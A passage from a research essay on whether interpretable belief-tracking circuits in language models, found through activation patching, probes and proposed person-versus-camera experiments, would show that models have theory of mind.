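Given all these results, the model could still have mind-specific machinery in the form of a special connection between general parts. Heads that track who is in the room might feed into heads that detect outdated records, and this connection might matter only for people. Sahin's finding that two groups of heads combine is compatible with this. However, any two tasks with different wording probably differ in some connection, so a difference alone would not show that the connection is specific to minds. The connection should also work for new characters, new verbs and new ways of learning about a change, and it should not matter when a camera replaces the person.

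Inferring a belief from what a character saw is the best candidate for a step specific to belief tracking. Tracking objects isn't enough for this step, since OLMo 2 13B tracked the wine but not what Marta knew about it. Nobody has fully traced the step. Steele and colleagues didn't locate the components responsible, and Prakash and colleagues couldn't determine what their visibility lookback fetches.

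OLMo's failure shows that the step is difficult, but it doesn't show that the step is specific to minds, because working out whether a camera was on when Ben repainted the cup may be equally difficult. One result in the companion paper counts slightly against such a specific step. In Qwen2.5-14B, a subspace trained on beliefs that the model had to infer almost completely controlled painted colours that it also had to infer (0.996 on the transfer scale). The model therefore seems to store the two results in the same form, though it could still compute them in different ways.

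Another reply is that human theory of mind also depends on general abilities. Nobody could pass the Sally-Anne test without memory, attention and language, and researchers dispute whether people also have a specialised process. Across four experiments, adults answered questions about false beliefs slightly faster than questions about equivalent photographs, but practice might explain such a small difference. It would be unreasonable to demand more separation in a language model than anyone has established in people. This reply defends the idea that a model built from general parts could have theory of mind, but it doesn't show that any circuit meets the specificity condition.

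Beliefs do differ from photographs in at least one respect. Suppose the blue cup is Ben's present for Carol, and Anna doesn't know this. A photograph of the cup is still a photograph of Ben's present, and it shows the present as blue. But if someone asks Anna what colour Ben's present is, she can't answer "blue", because she doesn't know that the present is the cup. A model that only matched objects to outdated colours would be right about the photograph but would wrongly predict that Anna would answer "blue". Steele and colleagues say that none of their stories test this difference.

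### Anna against the camera

An experiment to separate these views would need a person and a device whose information depends on the same events. It would also need three colours, so that "the colour that isn't real" doesn't identify the answer. For example:

- The cup is blue at nine. Ben repaints it red at ten and green at eleven.
- Anna watches until half past ten, then leaves. She thinks the cup is red.
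- In the matching version, a camera takes a picture every minute until half past ten. The cup in its latest picture is red.

If Anna or the camera stops at half past nine, the answer is "blue", and if neither stops, it is "green". The order in which the text describes these events should vary too. Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct would be a sensible first model, because it handles statements about visibility well and Sahin has already studied it.

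The researchers would copy activations from a donor story, with different colours, in which the observer stops at half past nine. In a test story where Anna leaves at half past ten, a successful patch changes the answer from "red" to "blue", a colour that the donor can't have supplied. They would do this at each layer with four combinations of donor and test story: person to person, device to device, person to device and device to person. If T is the share of patches that succeed, the cost of crossing between minds and devices is

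C = ½ (T person→person + T device→device) − ½ (T person→device + T device→person)

As an invented example, suppose the first two rates are 0.90 and 0.88, and the last two are 0.85 and 0.83. C is 0.05, and the model handles Anna and the camera in almost the same way. If the last two rates were 0.30 and 0.34, C would be 0.57. Donor stories should use a different person or a different kind of device from the test story. Otherwise, a high C might only reflect repeated words.

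The layers at which C is high would help distinguish the three positions. If the domain-general hypothesis is right, C should be low at every layer. If only the inference from seeing is specific to minds, C should be high in the layers that compute what the observer registered and low in those that retrieve the colour. If C stayed high up to the answer, that would suggest a more thorough separation. To confirm any difference, the researchers would ablate the components that transferred only between people. If the difference is real, this should worsen answers about Anna but not answers about the camera or the cup's colour at half past ten.

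The same materials would settle what the shared router does. In a story where Anna leaves at half past ten and the camera stops at half past nine, Anna thinks the cup is red, the latest picture shows it as blue, and it is really green. Researchers could copy a router trained on other people's beliefs into the neutral question "The cup is". The model should answer "red" if the router represents belief, but "blue" should be about as likely as "red" if the router only means "not the real colour".

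The questions should also include one about what Anna will do, such as which matching saucer she will fetch, because theory of mind is supposed to predict behaviour as well as identify beliefs. In the companion paper, Qwen2.5-3B had to report a colour and also apply a rule that assigned blue and green things to one person and red and brown things to another. A subspace that fully controlled the reported colour had no effect on who the model said should get the object. A subspace that controls how the model completes "Anna thinks the cup is" might likewise have no effect on its predictions about her behaviour.

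## What could a belief-tracking circuit establish about machine social cognition?

A circuit that controls how a model completes "Anna thinks the cup is" would explain how the model answers one kind of question. Most people who hear about such a circuit want to know something broader, such as whether the model understands Anna. Getting from that explanation to the broader conclusion requires several intermediate claims, each of which needs its own evidence.

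| Claim | Evidence it needs |
|---|---|
| The model represents what Anna saw or was told, and what she believes as a result | A simple probe recovers it in new stories whose wording doesn't give it away |
| It uses this to answer | Changing the representation changes the answer as predicted, and removing it spoils the answer |
| It does so across wordings and situations | The same change works when Anna hears of the repainting by telephone, sleeps through it or is one of several people in the room |
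| It uses this to predict and choose actions | The same change alters which saucer the model expects Anna to fetch, and what the model itself tells her |
| It has theory of mind in the sense applied to people | All of the above, and an agreed account of what people have |

In their textbook, van Duijn and colleagues distinguish evidence about a model's behaviour, about what its activations encode, and about whether the model causally uses what they encode. They consider a capability well supported when all three kinds of evidence agree. But all three could agree on stories about people leaving rooms even if the mechanism works for nothing else, so the table also covers other situations and action.

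### When is an internal state a belief about a belief?

*Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs* (Herrmann and Levinstein, 2024) proposes four standards for calling an internal state of a language model a belief: accuracy, coherence, uniformity and use. A state can meet each standard to a greater or lesser degree. The standards were written for what the model itself takes to be true, for instance that Paris is in France. They need some changes before they apply to what the model takes another agent to believe.

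Accuracy requires the decoded beliefs to be mostly true on questions where the model should know the answer, since otherwise they couldn't help explain its success. This standard is weak on its own because settled facts also tend to be widely accepted and easy to check online, and a probe may detect one of those properties instead of truth. When Herrmann and Levinstein added negated sentences such as "Paris is not the capital of France" to a set of common facts, the accuracy of one published method fell from over 80% to between 40% and 60%.

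The belief decoded for a fictional character such as Anna has to match what she would think, even when she is wrong. Herrmann and Levinstein considered asking only that a model's beliefs be reasonable given its evidence, but rejected the idea because reasonableness is harder to test than truth. A test of Anna's beliefs has to rely on reasonableness, because nobody can look up what she believes and the label depends on a judgement about what someone in her position would conclude. That judgement is much harder to make when she hears a rumour than when she leaves the room.

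A coherent model that treats a statement as true will treat its negation as false, and it will treat two wordings of the same statement alike. Attributed beliefs complicate this because the negation can go in two places. If Anna has never seen or heard of the cup, "Anna doesn't believe the cup is blue" is true and "Anna believes the cup isn't blue" is false. A probe trained only to sort statements into true and false for Anna has no label for statements she has no opinion about. Anna's beliefs may also contradict each other, so the coherence requirement applies only to the model's account of them.

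Under the uniformity standard, one decoding method should work across topics. Herrmann and Levinstein call this a pragmatic requirement. A model could track the truth differently for every topic, but then researchers couldn't read its beliefs about a new one. Herrmann and Levinstein cite evidence that the direction for truth can differ even between positively and negatively worded statements about cities. A representation of other people's beliefs should also be uniform across characters and across the ways they learn something. The lookback pointer doesn't meet this standard, since its subspace differs between CausalToM and BigToM.

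Finally, the model has to use the state as a belief. In Herrmann and Levinstein's example, a model advises someone who is going out in the rain. If researchers push its representation of "umbrellas help keep people dry" towards falsehood, it should start recommending the newspaper instead of the umbrella. Changing the model's representation of Anna's belief from "blue" to "red" should change which saucer it expects her to fetch, without changing its answer about the cup.

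How a belief affects behavior also depends on the agent's goal. Herrmann and Levinstein point out that true beliefs help a liar as much as an honest speaker. A model that represents Anna's mistake could correct her or take advantage of her, so researchers have to specify the task before they can predict what changing the representation will do.

### Predicting another agent and responding to it

Riemer, Ashktorab and colleagues (2024), in *Position*, distinguish literal theory of mind, the ability to predict another agent's behaviour, from functional theory of mind, the ability to adapt one's own behaviour to that agent. They count statements about the agent's beliefs as part of literal theory of mind. They argue that we cannot assume, as we do with people, that a language model with the literal ability will use it when it acts.

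They had models play 100 rounds of Rock, Paper, Scissors against an opponent that made the same move every time. They measured how well each model adapted by its regret per round:

regret = (1/T) Σ (reward for the best response − reward obtained)

Here T is the number of rounds. A win earns 1, a tie 0 and a loss −1. The best response always wins, while random play earns 0 on average and so has a regret of 1.

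| Player | Opponent's moves predicted | Regret if it acted on its predictions | Actual regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 95.6% | 0.07 | 0.97 |
| Llama 2 13B | 96.7% | 0.05 | 1.02 |
| Mixtral 8x7B Instruct | 96.7% | 0.05 | 0.54 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-32B | 63.7% | 0.54 | 0.07 |
| Simple learning program | 97.4% | 0.04 | 0.08 |

The two small Llama models predicted nearly every move their opponent made but did no better than random play. The distilled DeepSeek model, which reasons in writing before it answers, played almost perfectly but was poor at predicting what its opponent would do. So a system can meet the fourth claim in the first table, at least in a simple game, without doing well on questions about the other agent.

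These results don't show that the Llama models attributed beliefs to anyone, because predicting "Rock" after fifty rocks only requires continuing a pattern. Some of the failure to act came from the prompt. Llama 3 70B had a regret of 0.24 even when Riemer and colleagues told it the opponent's next move. Its regret fell to 0.10 when they also told it to maximise its reward and left out the table of payoffs. All these models date from early 2025 or before, so the exact numbers are weak evidence about current ones.

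The distinction still matters for circuits, because nearly all the experiments described in earlier sections end with the model answering a question. The prompt "Anna thinks the cup is" mentions Anna, her belief and the cup together just before the answer. If the model has to decide what to tell Anna without being asked what she believes, it may never use the mechanism.

Van Duijn and colleagues offer three possible explanations for a gap between what a model says and what it does. The model may lack the ability, it may have the ability but not use it unprompted, or it may form the representation without connecting it to its choice of action. To distinguish these, researchers could look for a representation of Anna's belief in the activations when nobody has asked about it, then change that representation and see whether the model acts differently. The textbook suggests doing this during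 a game such as Hanabi, in which players see one another's cards but not their own, and reports no known attempt. The companion paper by Steele and colleagues gives a small example of the missing connection, a subspace that controlled the reported colour but not who should get the object.

### What passing or failing the false-belief task shows

*A Systematic Review on the Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2025) describes a dilemma that Kosinski posed in the early dispute about GPT models. Either the standard tests are valid and models that pass them have theory of mind, or the models don't have it and the tests need to be re-examined. Psychologists questioned the false-belief task long before any language model passed it.

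Bloom and German (2000), in *Two reasons to abandon the false belief task*, argue that passing the task requires abilities besides theory of mind, and that someone can have theory of mind without being able to reason about false beliefs, so failure does not prove that theory of mind is absent. The usual task, for example, requires children to set aside what they themselves know. When Ghrear, Baimel and colleagues (2021) removed this requirement in *Are the classic false belief tasks cursed?*, younger children in a sample of 230 three- to six-year-olds were as likely to pass as older ones. A language model's preference for the true colour may hide its abilities in the same way, as the steering experiments on Mistral suggested.

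Passing the false-belief task isn't sufficient evidence of belief attribution either. From about the age of four, children who have mastered the task begin to fail the true-belief control, much as OLMo 2 13B does when the question contains "thinks". Schidelko and Rakoczy (2025), in *Why Do Children From Age 4 Fail True Belief Tasks?*, tested two explanations. One is that the children follow a simple rule that a person who saw everything will act successfully and anyone else will get it wrong. The other is that they do attribute beliefs but find such a trivial question confusing. The dispute continues, and *More Evidence for the Standard Account of Theory of Mind Development* defends the second explanation against the psychologist William Fabricius, who thinks that children under six or seven have only rules like the first.

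A child who uses this rule will pass any false-belief story with only two colours, because Anna can then be wrong in only one way. The rule is equivalent to a router in a model that represents only "not the real colour". Psychologists have to infer which process children use from their answers, but researchers can look for a model's process directly in its activations.

### Beliefs about beliefs about beliefs

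The third claim is about how broadly a mechanism applies. *Beyond Belief Nesting* (You, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested this with nested beliefs, using questions such as "Where does Amy think Ben thinks Carol thinks Dan thinks the cake is?" This question has four layers, but if all four people watched the last move together, and knew that they had, that one event is enough to answer it.

You and colleagues therefore count events instead of layers. For each shorter version of the question (where Amy thinks the cake is, where Amy thinks Ben thinks it is, and so on), they find the latest event in the story that determines the answer. The number of different events is the question's effective order. Only 2.5% of the four-layer questions in Hi-ToM had an effective order of four. The team then wrote 1,000 new questions in which every layer depends on a different event.

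Even some of these questions have shortcuts, because the right answer may match the cake's real location or the answer to a shorter version of the question. The team analysed two open-weight models, both larger than the small ones discussed here. On questions with at least two layers and a shortcut, Gemma 4 31B scored 64% and Qwen3-32B scored 56%. Both scored 10% when there was no shortcut.

To see which part of the story an answer came from, You and colleagues blocked attention from the question and answer to one paragraph at a time and measured how far the log-probability of the model's original answer fell. A fall of 12 makes the answer more than 160,000 times less likely.

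| Answer given | Paragraph hidden | Gemma 4 31B | Qwen3-32B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | The one that settles the whole question | 16.7 | 12.1 |
| Correct | One that settles a shorter version | 0.5 | 0.2 |
| Wrong, but right for a shorter version | The one that settles that shorter version | 12.6 | 11.2 |
| Wrong, but right for a shorter version | The one that settles the whole question | 0.01 | 0.13 |

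Errors of the kind in the last two rows made up 75% of Gemma's mistakes on four-layer questions and 50% of Qwen's. You et al. conclude that the models selected evidence for the wrong perspective. The numbers are consistent with this, but the experiment mostly shows which text a model took its answer from, not why it used that text. The paragraph about a move usually names the new location, so hiding that paragraph would make the location word less likely however the model had chosen it.

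The small effect in the second row doesn't indicate shallow reasoning either. By You et al.'s definition, the right answer depends only on the event that settles the question. The model may also have carried information about who was watching into the story's later paragraphs before it reached the question.

In a second experiment, they patched activations between three-layer questions that differed in one name. Information about the changed name went directly from that name to the final token, and patching the other names had little effect. The models therefore don't seem to build Amy's view of Ben's view of Carol's view one name at a time. The team cautions that the models could still form nested representations somewhere, for instance at the final token.

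The results suggest that a circuit for one or two levels of nested belief may not extend to more. Preliminary work by Steele and colleagues suggests that each level needs its own router. If so, the model can handle only as many levels as it learned routers for in training. A procedure that the model could apply repeatedly would not have this fixed limit.

However, people also struggle with four-layer questions, so difficulty with them is a poor reason to deny that a model has theory of mind. Twenty people who couldn't reread the stories got 6.7% of these questions right. Four frontier models averaged 20.0% when they answered at once and 60.5% when they could reason first.

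Gemma's accuracy on questions without shortcuts also rose, from 10% to 58%, when it only had to record who saw what and an ordinary program worked out the nested answer. But the model and the program produced this score together, so a circuit inside Gemma would explain only Gemma's part.

### Is a working mechanism theory of mind?

Suppose researchers found a mechanism that infers what a character believes from what she saw, works for new characters and situations, and guides both the model's predictions about her and what it says to her. The mechanism would fit Premack and Woodruff's original definition of theory of mind, and anyone who still denied that the model had theory of mind would have to explain what was missing.

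Herrmann and Levinstein argue that next-word prediction is what training rewarded, which leaves open how the model does it, so it isn't enough to object that the model only predicts the next word. Evolution rewarded reproduction, yet people came to track the truth, at least some of the time, because doing so helped them reproduce. It would also be unfair to dismiss the mechanism only because people track beliefs differently, a mistake that van Duijn and colleagues discuss as anthropocentric bias.

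A sceptic can accept all these experiments and still say that the model is only processing text about minds. In a thought experiment by Emily Bender and Alexander Koller, an octopus taps a cable between two islands and learns to imitate one of the islanders from the messages alone. It manages small talk, but fails when the other islander needs help against a bear, because it has never had access to anything the words refer to.

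The sceptic can add that whoever wrote the story had already noticed that Anna was out of the room, seen that this mattered and stated it. Someone in the room would have to pick this out from thousands of details that nobody mentions. The model only has to connect names with colours, perhaps using the same parts it uses for boxes and paintings.

The argument about authors is stronger and can be tested. It would be much weaker if the same mechanism worked on raw chat logs or video, where nobody has marked what matters. The octopus argument is harder to test, and it applies less well to models that also receive images or act on a computer and observe the results.

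Part of the disagreement is about which standard to apply. *Re-evaluating Theory of Mind evaluation in large language models* (2025) distinguishes between matching people's behaviour and matching the computation behind it. A circuit could in principle show that a model meets the stricter standard, but only if researchers knew what people compute. Psychologists still disagree about whether people apply a theory of how minds work, imagine themselves in the other person's place, or do both.

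*Theories of Mind as Domain-Specific Languages of Thought* (Chandra, Ragan-Kelley and colleagues, 2026) proposes a model of human theory of mind that is precise enough to compare with a circuit. It treats theory of mind as a small programming language with terms such as "knows", "wants" and "thinks", because people can reason about any number of agents, with any depth of nesting, using the same few concepts. In this model, thinking about a particular situation is like writing a program in that language.

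On this view, a circuit that tracks beliefs in a story about two characters and a cup is like a single program, and finding it wouldn't show that the model has the language in which such programs are written. To show that, researchers would need to find parts that the model recombines when a story adds a third character or asks what Anna wants instead of what she believes. Chandra and colleagues see the search for circuits as complementary to their own approach.

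### What a missing circuit would show

If a model reliably answers questions about Anna's belief, something inside it produces those answers, so a failed search can't show that no mechanism exists. The mechanism may be spread over too many parts to stand out, have backups that hide its effect, or store beliefs in a form that linear methods miss. There may also be several circuits that could each produce the answers.

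The model might instead track beliefs with many narrow rules. Nikankin and colleagues report that models do arithmetic this way, using a collection of heuristics. If so, a search using stories about someone leaving a room would find one set of components, a search using stories about telephone calls would find another, and neither set would work on the other kind of story. That would be good evidence against the third claim, even though each kind of story had its own circuit.

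To make a negative result informative, researchers should first show that the model passes balanced tests. They should also show that the same method, with the same number of stories, finds a known mechanism in that model, such as the one for tracking boxes. Finally, they should report the smallest effect they could have detected.

Even convincing evidence that a model has no belief-tracking circuit would matter only on some definitions of theory of mind. Riemer and colleagues say that an agent can adapt to others without an explicit model of their minds, just as reinforcement learning can produce the same behaviour with or without a model of the environment. Herrmann and Levinstein acknowledge that many philosophical accounts of belief don't require internal representations, but they look for them in language models because behavioural evidence is so limited. People who define theory of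 mind by what a system can do would therefore have no reason to change their view if no circuit were found, and to be consistent, they shouldn't treat the discovery of one as decisive either.

### From small models to large ones

A belief-tracking circuit in a seven-billion-parameter model would prove that training on text can produce one, but a larger model might use a different circuit. The absence of a circuit from a small model is even weaker evidence about large models, because the ability to track beliefs may appear only at a larger size.

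The best evidence that a mechanism carries over from one model size to another comes from repeating the experiment at several sizes, as Prakash and colleagues did with lookbacks. Only the developers can do this on most frontier models, and van Duijn and colleagues note that outsiders cannot easily replicate what the developers publish.

Researchers who can't inspect a large model's internals can still use a small model to predict its mistakes. If the large model retrieves party guests by approximate position, it should confuse neighbouring guests. If it reads evidence for too few layers of a nested question, it should often give the right answer to a shorter version of the question instead. Researchers can check both predictions through an ordinary interface. A match would be weaker evidence than an intervention, because different mechanisms can cause the same mistakes, but a clear mismatch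 would count against the idea that the large model works like the small one.

Comparing a small model with a large one is harder when the large one reasons in writing, because it may write down an inference that the small model's circuit has to make internally. Researchers should compare the two models when both answer without written reasoning, and study separately how the large one decides what to write.

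### From stories to conversation

*FANToM* (2023) moved theory-of-mind questions from narratives to conversations between several people, but the model still answers as an outside observer. When a model talks to a user, it is a participant. No narrator tells it what the user has seen, and usually nobody asks it what the user believes.

A circuit could in principle show that a model represents what its user doesn't know. Suppose an assistant has access to a calendar notice that Thursday's meeting has moved from three o'clock to four, and the user asks it to book a taxi to the meeting. In one version of the conversation, she has opened the notice. In the other she hasn't, so a helpful reply should mention the new time.

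Researchers would look for an activation that differs between the version where the user has read the notice about the new time and the version where she hasn't. They would then take the "hasn't seen it" activation from a conversation about something else, such as a change of hotel, and copy it into the version where she has read the notice. If the assistant then explains the new time to her, its replies depend on a representation of what she knows.

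The obvious shortcut is a rule about where the information appears, such as "explain anything that isn't in the user's own messages". To rule this out, the test should include some users who paste in a long email thread but say they haven't read it, and others who mention that a colleague has already phoned them about the change. Another version should distinguish users who don't know when the meeting is from users who are wrongly sure it starts at three, because both lack the same fact but only the second group has a false belief.

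Such a circuit might show that an assistant had represented the user's mistake even though its reply didn't mention it. This would help detect deception, which is one of Herrmann and Levinstein's reasons for wanting to measure what models believe. It wouldn't prove deception, since the assistant might have left out the new time because it seemed unimportant, or because the representation had no effect on the reply.

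The representation would also have to update as the conversation proceeds. Herrmann and Levinstein leave open how stable a model's own beliefs should be from one message to the next. The requirement is clearer for its beliefs about what the user knows, which should change when she learns something and not before, including when she learns it from the assistant's replies. Once the assistant has told her that the meeting starts at four, it should stop treating her as someone who doesn't know. A test in which the model only reads a story and answers one question can't show whether it makes this update.
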